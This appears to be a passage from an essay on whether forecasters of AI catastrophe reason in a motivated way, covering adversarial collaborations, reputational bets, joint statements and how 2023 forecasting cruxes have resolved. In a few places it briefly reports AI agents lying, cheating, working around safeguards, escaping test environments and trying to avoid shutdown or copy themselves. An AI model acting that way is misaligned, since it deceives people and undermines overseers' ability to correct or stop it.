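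Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that two rational people can update in opposite directions on the same evidence when its meaning depends on another belief they don't share. On the METR question, for example, a finding that alarmed most participants would reassure Ume, who thought only a well-behaved system would let testers see such abilities.

Because of this objection, neither the 2023 results nor a camp's consistent updating can prove whether that camp was biased. And as Aaronson's question about where priors come from implies, a motive might have biased a person's estimate years earlier, when they first settled on 1% or 50%.

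### Experiments that can separate them

One way around the problem is to give people a message from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. Michael Thaler did this for political beliefs in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). Participants first give their median guess for some number, meaning that they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below it. They then receive a message that the true figure is above or below their guess. The message comes either from a source that always tells the truth or from one that never does, and participants judge which.

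Since the participant thinks "above" and "below" are equally likely to be true, they should think the truthful source and the lying one are equally likely to have said "above", so the message gives them no clue about which source sent it. People still tended to trust messages that pushed their beliefs in the direction they preferred. Differences in priors can't explain this, because each person's message is built around their own prior.

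The design would transfer to AI quite easily. Researchers could ask both camps for their median guess of a published but little-known figure, such as how often a certain model tried to avoid being shut down in a test. They would then tell each participant that the true figure is higher or lower than their guess, and ask how likely the source is to be honest. If skeptics trusted "lower" more than "higher", or concerned participants did the reverse, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning, but it would not show how much the motive had affected anyone's estimate of catastrophe.

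Little and Nunnari used a different method because real information rarely comes in this artificial form. Their test relies on the fact that a Bayesian's final beliefs shouldn't depend on the order in which they learn things. A motive can affect how people read the evidence only if they learn which side they are on before they see it.

In their first experiment, participants read about real American ballot propositions and learned which party's supporters had endorsed them, either before or after reading reasons for and against. An endorsement from their own party had more than twice the effect of a favorable reason, which many people would take as a sign of bias. But the order made no difference, so there was no evidence that partisanship had affected how participants read the reasons. They may have given the endorsement so much weight because they believed that their party usually supports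 good policies.

The second experiment randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after seeing the information, those who argued in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against. When they knew their side from the beginning, the difference was nearly 12%. Differences between supporters of different parties and between people with different prior beliefs were small. Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that the situation matters more than personal traits.

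This is slightly worrying for adversarial collaboration, which deliberately puts people in an argumentative situation. The 2023 participants belonged to a camp from the first day, and they read their opponents' arguments knowing they would have to answer them. Asking them to summarize the other side may have counteracted this, but nobody has tested whether it does. An organiser could find out by having some pairs read new evidence before learning which position they will defend. Some could defend the opposite camp's view.

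Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a clean test of motivated reasoning has to manipulate the motive itself. Neither the 2022 tournament nor the 2023 exercise did this. Participants arrived with existing beliefs, careers and friends, and the organisers measured how they updated.

### What each side has at stake

Both camps include people with something to gain or lose, and most of the incentives pull in more than one direction.

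| | Reasons to prefer a high estimate | Reasons to prefer a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | Jobs and grants depend on others taking the danger seriously, and many colleagues are worried | False alarms damage their credibility |
| Staff and shareholders of AI companies | Danger can make the product sound powerful, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals | Restrictions could reduce the value of their shares, and few people like to think that their work is harmful |
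| Superforecasters | Having dismissed a real danger would be embarrassing | They have a reputation for caution, often earned by expecting little to change |

The superforecasters' stake is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve an employer, and it depends on how forecasts are scored. Under the Brier score, someone who gives 0.1% to a disaster that then happens gets a penalty of 0.998, and someone who gives 1% gets 0.980, so being ten times more dismissive adds little to the penalty. Under the logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, the penalties are 6.9 and 4.6. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks because it gives forecasters the strong aversion to underestimating a catastrophe that society ought to have.

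In the same study, Tetlock and his co-authors expected professional incentives to make specialists in nuclear proliferation overestimate risk. But in 1997, these specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, while other forecasters put it at 18%. The specialists were also better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, with more correct warnings and fewer false ones. The study was small and covered one subject in a quiet period, but it shows that having a stake in a danger doesn't always inflate people's estimates of it.

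AI experts, unlike the nuclear specialists, give higher estimates than generalists do. This could be because their stakes influence them or because they know more. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI safety. The 2023 data can't separate these explanations because profession and opinion overlapped almost completely. The researchers also published the forecasts under aliases, so outsiders can't compare them with each forecaster's employer or investments.

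A better test would follow people whose stakes change. If a researcher's estimate of AI risk rose in the months after joining a safety organisation, or fell after joining an AI company, that would suggest motivated reasoning, though new colleagues also bring new information. A stronger test would compare people who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have had similar beliefs beforehand.

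### Reputational bets and scorecards

It may be more practical to limit the damage from motivated reasoning than to identify who is doing it. Cotra (2026) points out in *Science and speculation* that scientists already work this way. They register their plans in advance and repeat one another's experiments because everyone has biases and conflicts of interest, and personal virtue "isn't as verifiable or scalable" as rules are.

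Tetlock and colleagues propose rules of this kind for adversarial collaboration, which they developed for a dispute about whether anyone can forecast world politics decades ahead. People who think it is hopeless can put any success down to luck or easy questions, while people who think it sometimes works can blame any failure on a bad sample or an immature field. Tetlock and colleagues draw on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who described a research programme as a hard core of assumptions surrounded by a protective belt of excuses that its supporters can adjust as needed.

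The first part of their remedy is a *reputational bet*. Before a joint study, each side states how likely it considers each possible result and how far each result would change its mind. In their example, the doubters give a 10% chance that experts will beat non-experts by more than a certain margin on forecasts over 25 years ahead, and the believers give it 50%. If the experts exceed that margin, the believers will have rated the result five times as likely as the doubters did. A previously undecided onlooker should then give the believers a 5/6, or 83%, chance of being right, and the doubters should change their minds as far as they had promised.

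The second part is a scorecard on which peer reviewers grade how each side responds to the results. *Threat Deflection* measures how forcefully a side dismisses findings it doesn't like. *Generativity* measures whether its explanations lead to new, testable predictions. A side may make excuses if they lead to such predictions. In the 25-year study, experts were no better than generalists at predicting changes to national borders. Believers who blame this on hurried working conditions and a less developed science would score high on both measures if they also proposed ways to check those explanations. A side fails if it breaks its promise without a testable reason.

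The method would suit the METR question well. Kim, a skeptic, promised to move from 0.02% to 5% if testers found dangerous autonomous abilities in a model. If they did, Kim might stay at 0.02% on the grounds that the model had only passed an artificial test. That would be pure deflection unless Kim also predicted that the model would fail a more realistic test, and agreed to move if it passed. A concerned participant who had promised to become less worried after a reassuring result might object that the model was hiding its abilities. They would then need to say how someone could expose a hidden ability, and what they would conclude if nobody found one.

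Tetlock and his co-authors accept that the grades would be partly subjective, since reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether someone is being dogmatic or justifiably cautious, but they expect the extreme cases to stand out. Choosing reviewers would be awkward because most qualified people in the field already have a view. The method also relies on participants having a reputation to lose, but the 2023 exercise protected them with aliases, so nobody can hold Kim and the others to their forecasts. Using real names would fix this, but anyone who changed their mind would have to do so in front of their friends and employers, which might increase the social pressure that the method is supposed to overcome.

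A participant could also avoid risk by promising to change very little whatever happens, which is why the rules call for bold bets. And a bet sets only how far someone's estimate moves, not where it starts. Keeping Kim's promise would multiply the estimated odds of catastrophe by about 260, so a skeptic who started at one in a million would end up at 0.026%.

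## Joint experiments, joint statements and bets

Reviewers can't check whether someone kept a promise to change their mind until there is a result, and a question about 2100 won't have one for decades. Adversarial collaborators in other sciences usually get a result within a few years because they can run an experiment, but they still rarely persuade each other.

### What the adversaries say afterwards

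Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, searched for published adversarial collaborations and contacted 87 people from 18 of them. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects answered a survey or gave an interview. When asked whether either side had shifted its beliefs by the end, ten said yes, seven said no, and twelve gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

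The 34% probably exaggerates how many people changed their own minds, because participants could say yes even if only the other side had moved. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved by similar amounts or that their adversary had moved towards them. Five thought their adversary hadn't moved far enough. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody said that the results favored the other side, perhaps because scholars whose theories did badly ignored the survey, or because motivated reasoning persists even in a carefully controlled collaboration.

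The survey can't show how often the method fails, because every respondent's project had finished or nearly finished. It also relied on respondents' memories of their earlier beliefs, and one of its authors, Tetlock, is a leading advocate of the method. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and nobody thought it worse. The usual benefit seems to be a better experiment and a more modest conclusion. The small changes in the AI forecasting exercises are fairly ordinary by this standard.

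### Income and happiness

One of the clearest successes began with two contradictory findings about income and happiness. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income but levels off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, while Killingsworth had asked people to rate their feelings on a continuous scale at various moments.

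In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), the two opponents, Killingsworth and Kahneman, reanalysed Killingsworth's data with a third researcher, Mellers. They started from a new hypothesis, that income affects a happy majority and an unhappy minority differently. They found the plateau only among the least happy 20% of people. Those people's happiness rises until an income of about $100,000 and then stops rising, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Happiness rises steadily with income among people in the middle of the happiness range, and it rises faster above $100,000 among the happiest.

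The collaboration also explained why the original studies had disagreed. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish a contented person from a delighted one, so once most people answer yes, the average has little room to rise. Killingsworth and colleagues conclude that both studies had missed how income changes the shape of the happiness distribution. Neither side had to concede that its data were wrong, which must have made agreement easier.

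### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger project had a less clear-cut result. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues tested two theories of how the brain produces experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central role. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and the theory's supporters think the relevant network is mostly towards the back of the brain.

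Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and the criteria for passing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active, and synchronised with one another, for as long as the picture was visible.

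In patients with electrodes implanted in their brains, the main analysis found the predicted pair of bursts at none of 655 prefrontal electrodes. The same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it. Integrated information theory passed the test of sustained activity, though activity at only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the picture lasted. It failed the synchronisation test, but its supporters could argue that the data were too sparse, because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas the test depended on.

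Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Each side wrote its own interpretation, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how researchers measure consciousness, notes that supporters of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data. The tests concerned the location and timing of brain activity, so a theorist can revise those details and keep the mathematical core, much as Lakatos would have expected. But the predictions did fail, and defenders of either theory now have to explain why.

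### What an experiment offers that a date in 2100 cannot

The consciousness researchers could show a picture for longer and see what changed, or check whether a missing signal appeared elsewhere, but nobody can rerun a century with more careful AI developers. An experiment can produce a result that neither side expected, as the happiness study did, while a forecasting question allows only the answers its writers thought of. A conditional forecast also mixes what an event would cause with what it would reveal about the world. An experimenter can separate the two by causing the event deliberately.

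The drawback is that two theories may predict little about the same experiment. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, the plan for another consciousness project, which compares three theories. A test that every theory makes a prediction about may not be central to any of them. They plan to run several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, and to have each theory's leader predict the result of every experiment and state how confident they are. They advise against judging the outcome until all the results are in.

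The 2023 search for cruxes had a similar difficulty, since none of its questions would have moved both camps far. Experiments might work better for parts of the dispute, such as whether AI systems tend to seek power whatever their goals. A skeptic and a concerned researcher could build a test environment together and agree beforehand which behavior would count as seeking power and which as following instructions. LeCun, who blames recent escapes on leaky environments, would have less reason to object to one he had helped design. The result would still not settle whether such behavior could lead to extinction.

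### Letting a language model organise the argument

Designing a joint test takes a lot of work, and AI may be able to do some of it. The project by Mellers and colleagues, published in June 2026, studied how people judge the share of minority faces in a display. People tend to overestimate this share, and the dispute was whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community.

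Language models extracted each side's claims from the published debate, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers then refined the designs and ran two experiments, varying the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when that ethnic group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

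Nobody ran the same project without AI, so we can't tell whether the models affected the outcome. The agreement may have come from the clear data, which the AI risk dispute lacks. The 2023 exercise would have benefited from such help, because its organisers had to sort through about 250 ideas for cruxes. But Mellers and colleagues also see AI as an impartial observer that can make the process seem fairer, and its impartiality would be harder to believe in an argument about whether AI is dangerous.

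### A statement of common ground

People who are willing to write down what they agree on can produce a joint statement without an experiment or a forecast. Two well-known visions of the future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, rapidly becomes superintelligent and, in one of its endings, kills everyone in 2030. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

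*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) is a joint text by authors from both sides. It contains 11 points of agreement. Several depend on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
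| AI before strong AGI | It will be a normal technology | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI within ten years | Life would not be normal | Whether it is likely |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this says about real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still fail at simple chores, such as booking a flight, in 2029 | How soon developers will fix this |
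| Overall importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat any system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| Critical systems | Today's AI should not run them autonomously | Whether it could ever be safe to hand them over |
| AI improving itself in secret | This would be dangerous | Whether it would cause an explosion in abilities |

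Both sides also want more openness from AI developers, independent audits, more technical expertise in government, and the gradual spread of AI through the economy.

The document came out of a two-day workshop that CSET hosted in July 2025, where some of the authors looked for strong disagreements about the near future. In a note published with the text in the magazine Asterisk, they wrote that they were "all quite surprised when the effort failed". The 2023 exercise, with different people and a different method, had also found no near-term question that explained much of the disagreement. Two independent failures are decent evidence that most of the dispute isn't about the near future. The authors say they are now working on measurements that would show early on which future is arriving.

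The two sides agree about the near future partly because the cutoff happened to be 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, so they only barely accepted that it probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Scott Alexander mentions in a letter to Steven Pinker that, less than a year after this prediction, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Mathematics may not be what they meant by science, but I doubt that the prediction will last until 2029. If both sides underestimated AI in the same way, their failure to find a near-term disagreement is less informative than it looked.

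The joint text gives no probability of catastrophe and leaves out most of what the two sides argue about elsewhere. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by the *AI 2027* side, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without solving alignment. Readers could easily mistake a list of agreed policies for agreement about the danger. The joint text is still useful to legislators, who can act on the agreed policies without deciding which side is right.

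### A forecast worth one bit

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, argued about how suddenly AI would improve. They looked for a question on which their forecasts differed and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win a gold medal in it, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

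Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. Instead, Christiano wrote down how he would change his mind if an AI won gold. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would also get "1 bit of epistemic credit", because he had given the event twice Christiano's probability. One bit doubles the odds, so someone who had trusted the two equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much.

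If no AI won gold, the credit would go the other way, but there would be much less of it. Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, so the same person should trust Christiano only 92/84, or about 1.1, times as much. This is about an eighth of a bit. Before the contests, Yudkowsky could expect to gain

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits,

and Christiano, using his own probabilities, about 0.04. They would have needed more than 20 independent bets of this kind before either could expect to gain a whole bit. Christiano acknowledged that such updates are slow and said he would have preferred a larger set of bets.

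In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard, as Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. A prediction market on the question then resolved as yes, with Christiano's agreement. There had been some confusion over whether the AI had to exist before the contest or only by the end of 2025. Christiano had warned that gold was a noisy test, because a fairly weak system might win it in a year with easy problems. After the result, one reader commented that they had lost track of which underlying views had led to the disagreement.

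Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't find a clean disagreement on the questions they thought mattered more, or one where Yudkowsky was the person predicting that something was very unlikely. Betting money might not have helped. They discussed a bet on whether the world economy would double within four years before the world ended, but Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world did end. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another person's bet, which had an agreed adjudicator. The bettor asked readers how to turn winning such bets into "people actually updating". The best answer I know of is Christiano's, which was to publish beforehand how much he would update, though it depends on honesty because nobody can check what he privately believes.

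### The Alexander–Pinker letters

In September 2026 Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, to a public debate with money at stake. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker has long been skeptical of such scenarios.

In Pinker (2026), *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker refused the debate. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead of who persuades the audience. In Alexander (2026), *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonorable.

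Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last and will at some point pass humans, and that abilities tend to rise together in both animals and AI. He also lists occasions when Pinker doubted further progress. In 2022, for example, they disagreed about whether larger models would learn to solve simple problems such as adding one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could later do.

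The trophy example is a fair point against Pinker's predictions about AI's abilities, but it is weaker evidence than Christiano's forecast because an opponent chose the example afterwards. It also doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, since the skeptics in the 2023 exercise expected very capable AI too.

In November, Pinker replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), but this didn't end the dispute. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also points out that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban. The letters explained both men's reasons much more fully than a forecast would, but the exchange had no moderator and no agreed test.

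### An audience at Harvard

Letters and debates are also meant for people who haven't made up their minds, who may be easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's estimates changed.

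About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change, because a few people in the middle can move the median a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 went up and six went down.

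| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The odds implied by the average answer rose by nearly 30% in about an hour. In 2023, eight weeks of discussion changed each camp's median by roughly as much. This fits the idea that committed people have already heard most of the arguments. The fall among experts is weak evidence because it comes from two people.

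The newcomers' shift may not reflect learning, either. They had just heard a persuasive author make his case, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. The speaker and the moderator also ran the study. The audience was unusual too. Its median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who come to an evening lecture may also not represent the wider public. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to communicate AI risk, argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action.

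The best reason for doubt is that, before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave roughly the same estimates as people who barely knew them. If hearing the arguments permanently raised people's estimates, the well-informed should have started higher. After the talk, the newcomers' estimates were higher than those of the well-informed. Surveying the same people again a few months later would show whether the increase lasted, and sending half of a future audience to hear a skeptic would show how much of it depends on who is speaking.

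## Following forecasters as the cruxes resolve

Surveying the same people again is also the best way to find out whether the forecasters of 2022 and 2023 changed their minds as they said they would. Researchers would ask the 22 participants in the 2023 exercise for their current estimates of the risk of catastrophe and compare these with their old conditional forecasts. Anyone can make a weaker check by looking at how the near-term forecasts turned out, which of the expected events have happened, and how much similar forecasters have changed their estimates.

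### The 2022 forecasts three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The 172 seems to count each date on a question separately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
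|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so any one result is one to two bits of evidence in the experts' favor. By the same measure, Yudkowsky's win over Christiano was one bit. Together, the four results are much weaker evidence than four separate tests would be, because they have a common cause in AI improving faster than almost anyone expected. If they were independent, the four ratios would multiply to about 65, and an observer who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should now favor the experts by 65 to 1, or six bits.

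The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In all of these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, and they were more accurate only when change was fast.

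Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula. These results give some support to the skeptics' habit of expecting slow change, though AI was a conspicuous exception.

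The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-range forecasts to judge whose long-range estimates deserved more trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various dangers by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This differs from a 2022 result that seemed to favor the skeptics, in which the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, rather than real events, had given lower estimates of extinction risk.

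The absence of a correlation is weak evidence, though. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of each forecaster's score, which hides real relationships. If luck produced three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

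### Eight of the 2023 cruxes in December 2026

Most of the 2023 cruxes also have until 2030 to resolve, but it is already possible to compare some of them with what participants said they would learn. The value of information (VOI) of a crux can be turned back into percentage points. For small changes,

typical change in P(U) ≈ √(4.6 × VOI × P(U) × (1 − P(U)))

where the typical change is the root mean square, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large changes. The question about AI solving famous mathematical problems had a median VOI of 0.0007 in the concerned camp. For someone at 25%, this gives √(4.6 × 0.0007 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.5 percentage points.

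The table does the same for eight cruxes, using VOI figures from Rosenberg and colleagues and starting estimates of 25% and 0.1%. The results are rough and don't show whether a crux resolving yes would make people more or less worried.

| Crux | Position in December 2026 | Typical change, concerned (points) | Typical change, skeptics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | It has happened, but a panel has to confirm it | 2.5 | 0 |
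| AI forecasts better than ten superforecasters | AI is roughly level with top forecasters; the test is due in 2030 | 2.0 | 0 |
| AI reliably writes long, bug-free programs | Depends on the standard for "reliably" | 2.9 | 0 |
| The US requires testing before deployment | A 2026 order restricting access to two models doesn't count | 0 | 0 |
| Two major powers declare war for at least a year | No two of the named powers are in a declared war | 6.3 | under 0.01 |
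| METR or a similar body finds dangerous autonomy | Needs a formal finding of three abilities together | 5.3 | under 0.01 |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | At least two still sound very worried | 7.4 | 0 |
| The median superforecaster reaches 5% | The survey is due in 2030 | 3.0 | about 0.1 |

The mathematics question asked whether an AI system would by 2030 be "responsible for the solution to at least one of" the Collatz conjecture, Hilbert's unsolved problems and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. By September 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes. The question still requires a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy to agree that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI, and they seem to have little reason to disagree.

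Forecasters did not expect this so soon. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, reports that in late summer 2025, experts on the institute's longitudinal panel gave a 20% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Even in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of its happening that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

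Participants' own answers in 2023 implied that AI's achievement in mathematics would have no effect on the median skeptic and little on the median concerned participant. If it has made the skeptics more worried, they misjudged their own reactions, as some concerned participants misjudged theirs to government policy. If it hasn't, one of AI's most surprising achievements has done almost nothing to settle the dispute about catastrophe.

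The forecasting question can't resolve early, because it asks whether an AI will be more accurate "in 2030" than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. Half of the questions must be about things with a long record of past values, such as the price of oil, and half about things without one, such as a small town's mayoral election. The closest test so far is a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each round, where zero means a tie.

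| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

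Another benchmark gives a similar picture, but people disagree about how to read it. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. The Metaculus contest avoids the problem by using live opponents, and it also shows hardly any gap. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind for similar reasons. In 2025 he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. He has since worked with a company that makes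 AI forecasters.

The coding question was whether, before 2030, an AI could reliably write "bug-free" programs longer than 10,000 lines. Writing that much code is no longer remarkable, so the answer depends on how strictly one interprets "reliably" and "bug-free". Metaculus, the source of the question, defines both terms in its rules. METR's published measurements don't settle the question, because they give the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, and an 80% success rate allows one failure in five.

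When Rosenberg and colleagues used the skeptics' probabilities that each question would resolve yes, the concerned camp's VOI roughly doubled for the coding question and more than tripled for the forecasting question. This is probably because many concerned participants already expected AI to succeed at both, so only a failure would have surprised them. The skeptics' estimates of catastrophe didn't depend on either outcome. Two camps can therefore disagree strongly about how fast AI will improve, see one side proved right, and end up about as far apart on catastrophe as before.

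### The slower questions

The question on testing concerned a US regulation "requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was an export-control order on models already released, so it doesn't count towards that question. Nor does it count towards a similar one on the institute's panel, on whether the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives such a restriction a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. But a testing rule wouldn't have changed the 2023 participants' median estimates of catastrophe, so its adoption alone would be poor evidence about what either camp now believes.

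The war question requires two of the US, China, the EU and Russia to "declare war officially to each other" for at least a year. An undeclared war wouldn't count, nor would a war between one of them and a smaller country. To last a year by the deadline of 1 January 2030, the war would have to start by the beginning of 2029.

Each year without a war is evidence, even while a question like this stays open. In 2023 the concerned camp's median estimate of the chance of such a war was 11.5%, and its median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 40% with a war and 18.9% without one. Treated as one person's beliefs, these figures imply a 21.3% chance of catastrophe overall. More than three of the roughly five and a half years in which the war could start have passed. If the risk of war was spread evenly over the whole period, the chance of one in the remaining time is now about 4.6%, and the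 estimate of catastrophe should have fallen to about 19.9%.

The METR question resolves yes only if an evaluator finds that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Cotra, who has spent years forecasting AI progress, writes that there are thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Such behavior makes a yes more plausible but doesn't meet the question's wording by itself. The skeptics wanted real demonstrations rather than theory, and they now have many more than in 2023, but not the kind they said would change their minds most.

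The question about alignment researchers resolves yes only if three of the five named people say that their estimates have halved. Neither Soares's book with Yudkowsky nor Christiano's 2026 estimate of takeover risk suggests that its author has become less worried, though Christiano's figure is for a different event. If neither has halved his estimate, a yes would require Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah all to say they have halved theirs. The median concerned participant said that a no would raise their estimate to 32.4%, the largest rise that any of these eight questions would cause if it resolves the way it is now heading.

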